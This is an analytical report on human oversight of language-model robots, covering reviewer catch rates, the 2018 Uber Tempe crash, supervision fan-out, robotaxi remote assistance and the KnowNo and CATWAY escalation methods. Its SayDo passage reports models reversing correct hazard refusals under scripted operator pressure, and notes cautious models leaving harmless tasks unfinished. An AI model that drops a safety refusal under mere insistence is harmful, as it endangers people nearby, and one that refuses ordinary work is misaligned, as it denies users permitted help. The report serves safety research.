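The closest experiment, reported in *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), tested whether 30 people could recognise incorrect plans for a puzzle in which a robot with two grippers moves balls between rooms. Each participant judged two plans from each of four planners and could earn a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting incorrect ones. One planner was a conventional program whose plans were always correct. The other three used GPT-4o, and half of their plans were wrong.

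| Planner | Plans judged correctly | When participants decided |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional program | 88% | Before learning whether the plan was correct |
| GPT-4o | 76% | Before learning whether the plan was correct |
| GPT-4o with explanation | 88% | After reading whether the plan was correct, and why |
| GPT-4o with revision | 69% | After choosing a line from which GPT-4o rewrote the plan |

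Guessing would have produced 50%. Every plan from the conventional program was correct, so the participants' 12% error rate on those plans consisted entirely of false rejections. If they also rejected 12% of GPT-4o's correct plans, they must have caught about 64% of its incorrect ones. They did much better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, but half of the plans were wrong, and a careful reader could find every mistake in the text, such as a robot leaving a room it was not in. A dangerous plan can be consistent, and the danger may depend on something the plan doesn't mention.

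Experts also struggle when a mistake is well hidden. Dissanayake and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect, though participants had been told that those checks covered only basic functionality. Participants corrected the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. Beginners corrected it in 17% of theirs and advanced programmers in 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This suggests that a household robot's owner would benefit more from knowing about chemicals or electricity than from being familiar with the robot.

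Reviewers were usually confident even when they missed the defect. In 79% of those tasks, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A system that relied on reviewers to say when they were unsure would therefore miss most of these failures. Time was a better indication, as reviewers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it.

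The approval prompt often leaves out what the reviewer needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of software agents damaging or mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action, and proposes approval prompts designed around consequences. For a robot, such a prompt could read "the phone will be under water" instead of "place the phone in the bowl".

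Explanations also have drawbacks. They raised accuracy in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but they were always correct and gave participants the answer before they decided. A planner that missed a hazard would leave it out of its summary, and a persuasive summary could make the reviewer less careful. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its filter for this reason, and found that the filter performed worse when it could read both the explanations and the results of the agent's earlier actions. A separate program or model should probably write the human reviewer's summary, based on the planned actions and the state of the room.

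An active task might make reviewers think harder, but the task has to involve the risk. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, choosing where GPT-4o should revise its plan did not improve participants' judgments. The drop from 76% to 69% could be chance, though the researchers suggest that participants may have assumed a revised plan was a better one. Having the person and the model draw up the plan together may work better. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned jointly with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the result. Joint planning gives a person a reason to think through each step, as AutoRT's teleoperators had to before moving the arm.

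A machine may depart from a plan even when the reviewer understands the plan well. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with agents for everyday tasks, the agent incorrectly executed 235 of the 717 tasks whose plans had the highest quality rating. It usually filled in a detail wrongly or produced an invalid action. A person who approves the step "put the pan on the burner" doesn't necessarily approve of doing so when there is a tea towel on the burner.

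### Deciding to refuse

People approve nearly everything that software agents ask them about. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code according to Anthropic's earlier post, and 97% according to the later one. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so high approval rates alone do not prove carelessness. But many users have stopped reviewing altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 80 incident reports in which the user, who would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session, had set the agent to approve its own actions.

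Reviewing an agent's work also takes effort, which the agent is meant to save. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) varied their supervision with the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. One said that following the agent too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it. The owner of a household robot may feel the same if they have to approve every step of emptying the dishwasher.

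People seem to review whole plans better than individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. The robot approval described here is closer to plan approval, which is a reason to expect a recall above the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for single commands. But people also reject harmless plans that aren't what they wanted, so the 39% doesn't measure safety.

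A person can also create a hazard by overruling a robot that has correctly refused. In *SayDo*, Benjamin Alt's benchmark of hidden hazards, a scripted operator answered each refusal up to three times, first offering reassurance, then claiming authority, and finally pointing out the downside of refusing and repeating the request. Although none of these replies contained new evidence about the hazard, they overturned 10% of refusals in chat and 22% in closed-loop control, and led to 41% of all unsafe episodes. In closed-loop control, the initial reassurance alone produced 86% of the reversals.

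The models differed greatly in how often they gave way to the operator. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did in 1,131 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original dangerous instruction in only 2 of 220 closed-loop episodes, but did so in 54 more after the operator insisted. In one laboratory task that resembled a kitchen mistake, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found that a tube contained *Salmonella* and refused to put it in the reagent fridge. When the operator replied that the fridge was fine, it complied, as it did in nine of its ten attempts at this task.

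Since the operator was scripted, the experiment does not show how often real people would insist. They would sometimes have good reason to, because the most cautious models also left many harmless tasks unfinished. But an operator who has seen many mistaken refusals may assume the next one is mistaken too, and override it even when it is correct.

Alt suggests that robots need rules for what an override must contain, such as an explicit acknowledgement of the specific hazard, but has not tested this. The operator in the example would have to confirm that the tube contains *Salmonella*. Clicking to confirm a hazard the robot has already named could become as automatic as other approvals, so the operator might instead have to write why the hazard does not apply. Anthropic uses a stricter rule for some software actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Its filter is designed never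 to approve them, so the user has to leave the filtered mode or run the command personally. The equivalent for a robot would be to make the operator pour by hand, which would give them a reason to read the labels.

### Acting in time

Unlike a person monitoring a moving machine, a person approving plans can usually take as long as they need. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted by Uber with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB found that the operator had been streaming a video on her phone for the whole trip and had spent nearly a third of that time looking down towards the phone.

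| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 seconds | The driving system detects the pedestrian, but does not identify her as one |
| 3.9 seconds | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could be expected to see her |
| About 2 seconds | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car in time |
| About 1 second | The operator looks up |
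| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer away |

The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver in the Tempe crash would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start braking. A supervisor may have no more time than that to stop a robot that is pouring one liquid into another or carrying a cup over a power strip. Shorter shifts would not have solved the problem in Tempe, because the operator had been driving for only 19 minutes.

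Uber's engineers had removed other safeguards on the assumption that the operator would be paying attention. To reduce false alarms, they had designed the system to leave hard braking to her when it detected an emergency. They had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking to avoid possible radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. A robot developer would repeat the mistake by loosening a filter or a force limit because a person is watching.

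About five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, leaving one person to watch the road and record observations on a tablet. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency among the contributing factors.

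When testing resumed in December 2018, Uber put a second operator back in the car and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator in the car and sends a report to a supervisor when the person driving looks away from the road for several seconds. Such a system would probably have detected the operator in Tempe looking at a phone, but it would not detect an operator who was looking at the road while thinking about something else.

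## How many plans and robots one person can supervise

The operator in Tempe had only one car to watch, but most robots will be worth supervising only if one person can cover many plans or machines. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how many.

### Adding a reviewer to a filter

Under approval, an unsafe plan runs only if the planner proposes it, the filter accepts it and the reviewer accepts it too. The expected number of unsafe plans that run is therefore

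N × p × (1 − r) × (1 − h)

where N is the number of proposals, p is the share of them that are unsafe, r is the filter's recall, and h is the share of the filter's misses that the reviewer catches.

At the rates in AutoRT's sample of ordinary scenes, 1,000 proposals would include about 120 unsuitable tasks, and the filter would accept 54 of them. A reviewer with h = 0.9 would let through about 5 of the 54, and one with h = 0.5 would let through 27. Either reviewer would have to read all 826 tasks the filter accepted, which would take about 7 hours at 30 seconds each. The better reviewer would find an unsuitable task every eight or nine minutes.

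Now suppose only 1% of proposals are unsafe and the filter catches 98% of those. One proposal in 5,000 is then unsafe and accepted. Someone who reviews 10,000 plans at 30 seconds each spends about 83 hours, or two working weeks, and sees two unsafe plans. With h = 0.5, they stop one of them.

### Measuring the reviewer's contribution

It is tempting to estimate h by giving a reviewer a set of unsafe plans and counting how many they reject. But most of the plans in such a set would be ones that the filter rejects anyway. Let u be the reviewer's catch rate on all unsafe plans, and c their catch rate on those the filter rejects. Then

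u = r × c + (1 − r) × h

With r = 0.98, h makes up only 2% of the result. A reviewer who catches exactly what the filter catches would score 98% but add no protection.

If the reviewer's misses were unrelated to the filter's, h would equal u. In Anthropic's experiment with coding agents, u was 13.6% but h was about 5%, so using u instead of h in the formula would overestimate the testers' contribution by a factor of 2.6.

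One reason for such a gap is that some hazards are invisible to both the filter and the reviewer. Suppose 60% of the filter's misses depend on something the plan doesn't mention, such as the route of the arm or the contents of an unlabelled bottle. A reviewer who sees only the plan and doesn't know the room can't get h above 0.4, however carefully they read.

Measuring h directly requires plans that the filter has wrongly accepted, and a good filter accepts few of them. If the filter wrongly accepts one proposal in 5,000, a developer would have to go through about 250,000 proposals to collect 50 such plans. Planting dangerous plans in the reviewer's queue is quicker, but it measures h only if the filter would have accepted them.

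### The cost of each unsafe plan found

The table shows how the reviewer's job changes as the filter improves. It assumes 10,000 proposals, 100 of them unsafe, a reviewer with h = 0.5, and a filter that rejects almost no safe plans. The reviewer spends about 83 hours in every case.

| Filter's recall | Unsafe plans accepted by the filter | Unsafe plans that run | Hours of review per unsafe plan stopped |
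|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 3.3 |
| 80% | 20 | 10 | 8.3 |
| 98% | 2 | 1 | 83 |
| 99.8% | 0.2 | 0.1 | 830 |

The better filter is safer in every row, but the reviewer achieves less and less for the same work. The last two rows probably overstate what the reviewer achieves, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

At a wage of $20 an hour, the 83 hours needed to stop one unsafe plan would cost about $1,700. Whether that is too much depends on the harm prevented, so reviewing every plan with equal care makes sense only if any of them could cause serious harm.

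A developer can also spend the money on improving the filter. Raising its recall from 98% to 99% prevents as many unsafe executions as adding a reviewer who catches half of the misses. If the stricter filter refused another 1% of safe plans, checking the roughly 100 extra refusals would take 50 minutes, compared with 83 hours for the added reviewer. But this works only if the filter can be made to catch hazards it currently misses.

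Having to approve each plan also limits how many robots one person can supervise. A person who spends 30 seconds on each plan can review 840 plans in 7 hours. If each robot writes 100 plans a day, that is enough for eight robots. Each robot stands still while it waits for an answer.

### Fan-out

Under monitoring, the person doesn't have to read every plan, so the limit depends on how long each robot can do without them. Robotics researchers estimate it with a measure called fan-out, which *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) credits to Olsen and Goodrich:

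fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum, and interaction time is how long a person needs to help it. If a laboratory robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help, the fan-out, or number of such robots one person can supervise, is 9/1 + 1 = 10. The person helps each robot in turn and returns to the first just as it needs help again. If a better planner extends the neglect time to 19 minutes, the fan-out doubles to 20.

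Some researchers leave out the "+ 1" and divide the average interval between interactions by the interaction time. The two versions agree if the interval runs from the start of one interaction to the start of the next. *FleetScape* (2026) used the version without the "+ 1" to choose the size of a drone fleet for a study. In pilot tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these interactions were take-offs, which took around 5 seconds, and the rest took 38 to 51 seconds. These timings imply a fan-out of roughly 9 to 12 drones.

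Other estimates vary with the task. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* cites earlier work in which one operator commanded 8 to 12 robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about 8 simulated robots in a search task. *Plan or not* (2014) calculated a fan-out of 2.30 in a search-and-rescue task for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that could not. Robots that plan for themselves therefore seem to need less attention, but at a fan-out of 2.30 each one still takes up 43% of a person's time.

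These estimates are for robots that become less useful when nobody attends to them. A robot that might pour bleach into acid needs closer watching, because the supervisor may have only a couple of seconds to notice. If the supervisor must look at each robot every 3 seconds and each look takes 1 second, the neglect time is 2 seconds and the fan-out is 3. This is close to AutoRT's practice of giving one person 3 to 5 moving robots. A fan-out of 3 holds only if the supervisor never has to intervene, because helping one robot for a minute would leave the other two unwatched.

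A fan-out of 10 or more is therefore realistic only when robots can signal that they need help or stop safely by themselves. That figure is weak evidence of how many robots a person can watch for unexpected danger.

### When several robots need help at once

Fan-out is based on averages, so it doesn't account for several robots needing help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) timed how much human help a single robot needed while it practised four manipulation tasks. In the most demanding task, which involved a test tube, a person intervened for 42 of 1,365 seconds. At that rate, ten robots would take up 30.8% of one person's time, compared with 8.5% for ten robots doing the easiest task. The paper presents these figures as estimates, not as results from a test with ten robots, and notes that they set no upper bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

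Queueing theory can fill part of this gap. The next table applies a standard model to the laboratory robots discussed earlier, which work for 9 minutes on average and then need 1 minute of help. In the model, both times vary randomly, one person helps one robot at a time, and a robot that needs help stays stopped until the person has finished helping it.

| Robots | Share of time the person is busy | Average wait before help starts | Robots stopped at any moment, on average |
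|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 13 seconds | 0.4 |
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds | 0.7 |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes | 2.5 |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes | 6.2 |

With ten robots, which is exactly the fan-out, a quarter are stopped at any moment. Increasing the number to 15 adds only about 1.3 working robots, because the supervisor has almost no time left. A developer who wants quick answers from the supervisor has to use far fewer robots than the fan-out, which will often leave the supervisor idle.

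If two people supervise 20 robots together, the average wait drops from 2 minutes to about 1 minute 23 seconds, because either of them can take the next call.

The model also assumes that robots need help independently of one another, but robots running the same software may need it at the same time. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into the same freeway construction zone, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). If all three had called one supervisor at the same time, two would have had to wait, even if the supervisor's average workload was low. A faulty software update could cause a whole fleet to need help at once.

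The danger of a robot waiting for a human's answer depends on what the robot does in the meantime. Aurora requires its driverless trucks to remain safe even if nobody answers their requests, by carrying out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). A household robot can usually put down a cup and wait, but it has no equally safe default if it has just put a pan of oil on a hot burner.

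### Remote assistance in practice

The best-known figures on how many machines people oversee come from driverless taxis. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) states that about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for about 43 vehicles. The number of vehicles on the road per agent must be lower, since some are always parked or charging. The February ratio may also be out of date, since Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reports that the fleet had grown to 4,488 by the end of November.

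Waymo's agents work on call. When a vehicle sends a request, the next available agent answers within seconds and then returns to a shared pool. In its letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo writes that the vehicle resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent replies. Because the agents don't monitor vehicles, the ratio of one agent to 43 vehicles doesn't justify having one person watch 43 robots.

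Seventy agents on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. Waymo provided more than 400,000 rides a week at the time, so each ride had less than two minutes of agent time, including the time agents spent waiting for calls. Waymo has a commercial interest in showing that its vehicles need little help. It and the six other companies that Markey questioned all refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). Without that frequency, outsiders can't calculate a neglect time or check whether the staffing is adequate.

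The companies' letters describe how they handle queues. Zoox tracks how busy its assistants are in real time and can call in more staff, pass work to another centre or take robotaxis out of service. The last option is important because it reduces the number of robots when people can't keep up. Tesla assigns requests through a queue and, as a last resort, lets an assistant drive the car remotely at up to 10 mph. Work schedules also differ. Assistants at May Mobility get a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks.

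People can also introduce errors. Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. But his office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. The formula for unsafe executions omits such errors because it assumes that a reviewer can only remove unsafe plans. An assistant who can suggest actions can also add unsafe ones, so those suggestions need their own filter.

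Failures matter less in warehouse work, because a robot that can't reach an item can often leave it for someone else. Usually, robots handle routine items and remote staff deal with the exceptions. *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested a version of this with one person guiding four robots through cluttered scenes at once. With a limit of 5 minutes per scene, 20 scenes would take at most 25 minutes of the person's time, compared with 100 minutes if the robots worked one at a time. But planning took slightly longer and the robots succeeded less often. The experiment measured completed tasks and did not test whether the person noticed hazards.

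Supervising home robots raises a privacy problem that supervising warehouse robots largely avoids. When 1X announced its home humanoid NEO in 2025, it offered to have an employee operate the robot remotely for chores it had not yet learned. Motional, a robotaxi company, lets its remote agents see through the car's exterior cameras but not see or hear inside the cabin. A home robot's operator cannot be restricted in the same way, because preventing an accident in the kitchen requires seeing the kitchen and whoever is in it.

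Measures that make supervision more efficient can reduce privacy. A shared pool of supervisors shortens waits, but many strangers may see inside a home over a year. Supervisors who reviewed only the written plan would see much less, but they would miss hazards that appear only in the camera image. Having owners review their own robots' plans avoids the problem but loses most of the labor saved by having one person supervise many robots.

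### A test of human help for robot teams

In *HMCF*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured what a person adds to a team of robots directed by language models. One model assigns tasks, and a separate model for each robot checks whether that robot can carry out its task. They tested the system in simulation on 50 tasks in settings such as a house and a restaurant. Each task needed at least three robots and was repeated ten times. If the models disagreed over reassigning a task, they could ask a person, who could give only one answer, "yes" or "no".

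The teams completed 92.4% of tasks with the person and 88.2% without, a difference of 4.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues describe this as a 4.76% improvement, which is the relative increase. When they also removed each robot's check of its own task, success fell another 11.6 points to 76.6%, so the automated check contributed almost three times as much as the person.

An ordinary supervisor might add even less than 4.2 points, because the person in the experiment was a robotics expert who knew the simulator and whose answers were all correct. The experiment measured success, not safety. Its results don't include how many questions the person answered or how busy they were, so they can't be used to calculate a fan-out or a value for h.

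In a laboratory trial, one person worked with two wheeled robots and a robot dog to look for apples. The robots divided up the search and asked for help when none of them could reach the apples. Li and colleagues acknowledge that running dozens or hundreds of robots is still difficult, partly because of the volume of communication.

### How many plans before approval can end

Withdrawing approval multiplies the number of unsafe executions by 1/(1 − h), where h is the share of the filter's misses that the reviewer was catching. If the reviewer was catching half of them, the number doubles. If the reviewer was catching 5%, as in Anthropic's experiment, it rises by only about 5%, and the developer loses little by using the reviewer's time elsewhere.

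Removing the reviewer requires evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. By the rule of three, showing that at most a share q of accepted plans are unsafe takes about 3/q plans without a failure. This assumes that every failure is noticed. Many unsafe plans do no damage by luck, so one that the reviewer overlooks may be recorded as safe. If the reviewer catches only a share h of unsafe plans, the test takes about 3/(q × h) plans.

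The table applies this to a robot that carries out 100 plans a day.

| Highest acceptable rate of unsafe plans | Plans needed if h = 1 | Review time at 30 seconds a plan | Plans needed if h = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 9,000 | 75 hours | 18,000 |
| One a year | 109,500 | 910 hours | 219,000 |
| One in ten years | 1,095,000 | 9,100 hours | 2,190,000 |

A fleet of 100 robots could collect the 109,500 plans in 11 days, although plans for tidying similar living rooms would provide less evidence than the same number of plans for more varied rooms. Adding robots doesn't reduce the review time. At one unsafe plan a year, the review would take one person about half a year of full-time work, which a manufacturer can easily afford but a single household can't. A manufacturer could therefore pay for careful review during a trial period and then let customers use the robot without approving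 every plan, as long as their homes resemble those in the trial.

One unsafe plan does not have to end the trial, but it raises the number of plans required from 3/q to about 4.7/q, or roughly 173,000 plans for the yearly rate with a perfect reviewer. A developer should decide in advance how many failures to allow, because extending the trial after each one until the results look good enough would make the robot seem safer than it is.

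A robot that only just meets the target will usually fail a trial that allows no unsafe plans. If its true rate of unsafe plans is half the acceptable rate, q, it has about a 22% chance of completing 3/q plans without an unsafe one. At a tenth of q, the chance is about 74%. To stop requiring human approval after the first trial, a developer therefore needs a planner and filter much safer than the level they have to prove.

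## Asking a person only when the robot is unsure or the stakes are high

A manufacturer can stop requiring approval of every plan and still keep people on call. The robot then needs an escalation trigger, which is a rule for deciding which plans to ask a person about.

| Trigger | The robot asks when | Unsafe plans it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The planner has no clear favourite among the possible next steps | Those the planner is sure about |
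| Disagreement | One check accepts the plan and another rejects it | Those that every check accepts |
| Flagged hazard | The model mentions a danger before acting | Those whose danger the model doesn't mention |
| Fixed list | The plan contains a listed action, such as pouring a chemical | Those that contain only unlisted actions |

The person can stop only those of the filter's misses that lead to a question. Let t be the share of misses that do, and a the share of those that the person refuses. The share of all misses that the person stops, h, is now t × a. If 40% of the misses lead to a question, h is 0.36 when the person refuses 90% of those, and at most 0.4 when the person refuses them all.

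### How KnowNo decides when to ask

KnowNo is the best-known method for having a robot ask a person for help when it is unsure. Researchers at Princeton University and Google DeepMind introduced it in *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). In their main example, someone tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction doesn't say which bowl to use, and the metal one could start a fire.

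KnowNo has the language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is used as its confidence in that option. These confidences may be badly wrong, so KnowNo applies conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses tasks with known answers to set the confidence level below which the robot can rule out an option.

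The developer first collects N calibration tasks, and a person marks the correct option in each. Every task gets a score:

score = 1 − the model's confidence in the correct option

The developer also chooses an acceptable error rate, ε. A program sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

This score is the conformal quantile, q. On a new task, the robot keeps every option that the model gives a confidence of at least 1 − q. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.

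Here is an example with ten invented calibration tasks.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the correct option | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.85 |

With an acceptable error rate of 20%, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9. The ninth score is 0.60, so the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.40. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal bowl 0.43, the robot keeps both and asks a person. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, the robot puts the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

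The method works because the score of a new task of the same kind is equally likely to fall at any rank among the ten old scores and itself. It therefore has at least a 9/11 chance, or about 82%, of being no higher than the ninth-lowest old score. When it is, the options the robot keeps include the correct one.

A lower error rate requires more calibration tasks. At 5%, k would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the robot would have to keep every option and ask every time. The minimum is 1/ε − 1 tasks, which is 99 for an error rate of 1% and 9,999 for 1 in 10,000. Ren and colleagues labelled 400 single-step tasks in about 1.5 hours, so labelling 9,999 would take about a week. But with the minimum number of tasks, q is the highest score, so a single task in which the model gave the correct option almost no confidence would make the robot keep nearly every option and ask nearly every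 time.

### How often KnowNo asks

Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on a fixed arm that sorted toy food by a person's preferences. They aimed for 85% of plans to be correct in the kitchen and 75% in sorting. The table compares KnowNo with an uncalibrated threshold, which they adjusted to produce the same share of correct plans, and with a robot that never asked.

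| Test | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen | Uncalibrated threshold | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen | Never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting | Uncalibrated threshold | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting | Never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

Asking for help made the plans much better, but the robot needed it on two kitchen tasks in three. Many of the instructions were deliberately ambiguous, so the robot should ask less often in an ordinary kitchen. It asks more often when the planner is weaker. With GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans was still 87%, but the robot would have asked for help on about 86% of tasks.

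The 87% success rate is an average over the tasks the robot asked about and those it did alone, so it is a poor measure of how often the plans no person sees are correct. If the person always answers correctly, the robot can take a wrong action only when it doesn't ask. It acted alone in 33 of every 100 kitchen tasks, and up to 13 of those 33 plans may have been wrong. The number is lower if the robot sometimes asked but offered no correct option, because the person would then have halted it.

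### What the guarantee covers

KnowNo guarantees that, on tasks like those in the calibration set, the robot will keep the correct option at least as often as the developer specified. An unlucky calibration set could still produce too lenient a threshold, so Ren and colleagues made theirs slightly stricter to ensure that the guarantee holds for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

The guarantee is an average across tasks, and it counts dangerous and harmless mistakes equally. If 10 of 100 tasks involve a hazard, a robot could get all 10 wrong and still succeed on 85% of tasks overall. "Correct" also means what the user wanted, so putting the metal bowl in the microwave is correct if the user wants it there.

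The guarantee also does not extend to a new environment. A robot calibrated in an office kitchen has no guarantee in a laboratory, where the model may be confident about different things. Robust versions of conformal prediction, such as the one proposed in *When Environments Shift* (2026), are intended for changing conditions. They generally allow for limited change by keeping more options, so the robot asks more questions.

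The robot also needs an accurate description of the scene. In one task in *SayDo*, the benchmark of hidden hazards, a household asks the robot to pick up a mug that is only a picture on a monitor. When a text log described the mug as "on the screen", most models treated it as a real mug standing on the monitor, and the robot tried to grasp it in 50 of 60 episodes. A planner given a misleading description may not be unsure, so it may not ask a person.

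Finally, the person has to answer correctly, and a question about an ambiguous instruction doesn't necessarily draw attention to a danger. Someone asked to choose between two bowls may think about which one they want for lunch and not about the risk of fire.

### Later versions of the method

Calibrating a plan with several steps is harder because each action changes what the robot sees next. KnowNo scores a whole sequence by its least confident correct step and applies the resulting threshold at every step. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that the statistical assumption behind this method is less plausible for sequences. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) calibrates the threshold for requesting help more directly, by running complete tasks and checking whether each one succeeds. This also counts small errors that cause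 a failure several steps later.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction to calibrate a vision-language model that checks a robot's proposed actions against the user's instruction. *CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the planner to leave fewer options open, and reports fewer requests for help than earlier methods. This saves human time, but a planner trained this way also needs to be tested to see whether it has become more decisive about dangerous options.

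If someone asks for an object that isn't in the room, the robot should say so rather than ask a person to choose among options. *Risk-Aware Semantic Grounding for Trustworthy LLM-Based Robot Planning* (2026) therefore measures separately whether an instruction is ambiguous, refers to something that doesn't exist or contradicts what the robot knows about the scene. The robot then executes the instruction, asks for clarification or rejects it.

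### Asking more when mistakes cost more

In *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026), the threshold for asking depends on how bad each mistake would be. The operator fills in a table of costs, and the robot chooses the response with the lowest expected cost. Derner used these values:

| Response | Clear instruction | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
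| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost because the person may insist on it.

Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. The average penalty is 20(1 − p) for executing it, p + 2(1 − p) for asking, and 4p for refusing. Executing has the lowest penalty if p is above 18/19, or 94.7%, and refusing has the lowest if p is below 40%. Between these values, the robot asks. If the operator raises the penalty for an unsafe action from 20 to 100, the robot must be 99% sure before it acts, but it still refuses only below 40%, so it asks more often without refusing more often.

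The probabilities come from asking a language model ten times whether the instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and once for separate ratings of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. Derner used 432 labelled household instructions to learn how to combine these answers. He then tested the system on other household instructions and on two kinds of robot it had not been fitted to, an arm in a production cell and an indoor delivery robot.

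He ran three small models, each with and without a short reasoning step. With the cost table, none of these six versions chose to execute any of the 142 unsafe instructions. However, with a simple prompt to answer "execute", "ask" or "refuse", the models chose to execute only one unsafe instruction in 852 decisions, so the test doesn't show that the cost table made the robot safer. The table's clearest advantage was a lower total cost across all kinds of mistakes. With it, the models chose to execute 72% of clear household instructions, compared with 92% for the simple prompt, and asked for help with about 29% of all instructions, compared with 23%. A rule modelled on KnowNo also executed no unsafe instructions, and its total cost outside the household was about the same as the cost table's. The models judged only text, and the test didn't involve a moving robot.

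### Confident errors

An uncertainty trigger won't call for a person when the planner is confident and wrong. These triggers measure how much a model's answers vary, but a model that lacks a piece of knowledge can give the same wrong answer every time. For example, none of the models that agreed to put a can of compressed air on a burner mentioned an explosion, so their answers showed no doubt that a trigger could detect.

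Asking a model the same question repeatedly often reveals little about whether its answer is right. In Derner's calibration set, all ten answers agreed for 74% to 98% of the instructions, depending on the model. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning gave unanimous "clear" verdicts on 199 household test instructions, and 38 (19%) were wrong, although some of the labels were debatable. Its 42 unanimous "clear" verdicts for the production cell and the delivery robot were all right.

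A developer can't tell from the model's unanimity alone which of these situations a robot is in. One version of the system, which relied only on the ten votes, learned from the household errors to distrust Gemma's unanimous verdicts. It then needlessly asked about all 42 clear instructions in the new settings. A version that had learned in the new settings might have made the opposite mistake in the home.

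A second check can expose a confident error by disagreeing with the first. Suppose two filters each reject 90% of unsafe plans and wrongly reject 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. Only 1% of unsafe plans pass both filters, and the filters disagree on 18% of plans, whether safe or unsafe. If 10 of 1,000 plans are unsafe and the robot asks a person whenever the filters disagree, the person receives about 180 questions, of which about 2 concern an unsafe plan. Human reviewers do badly on tasks where hazards are this rare, at about 1% of cases.

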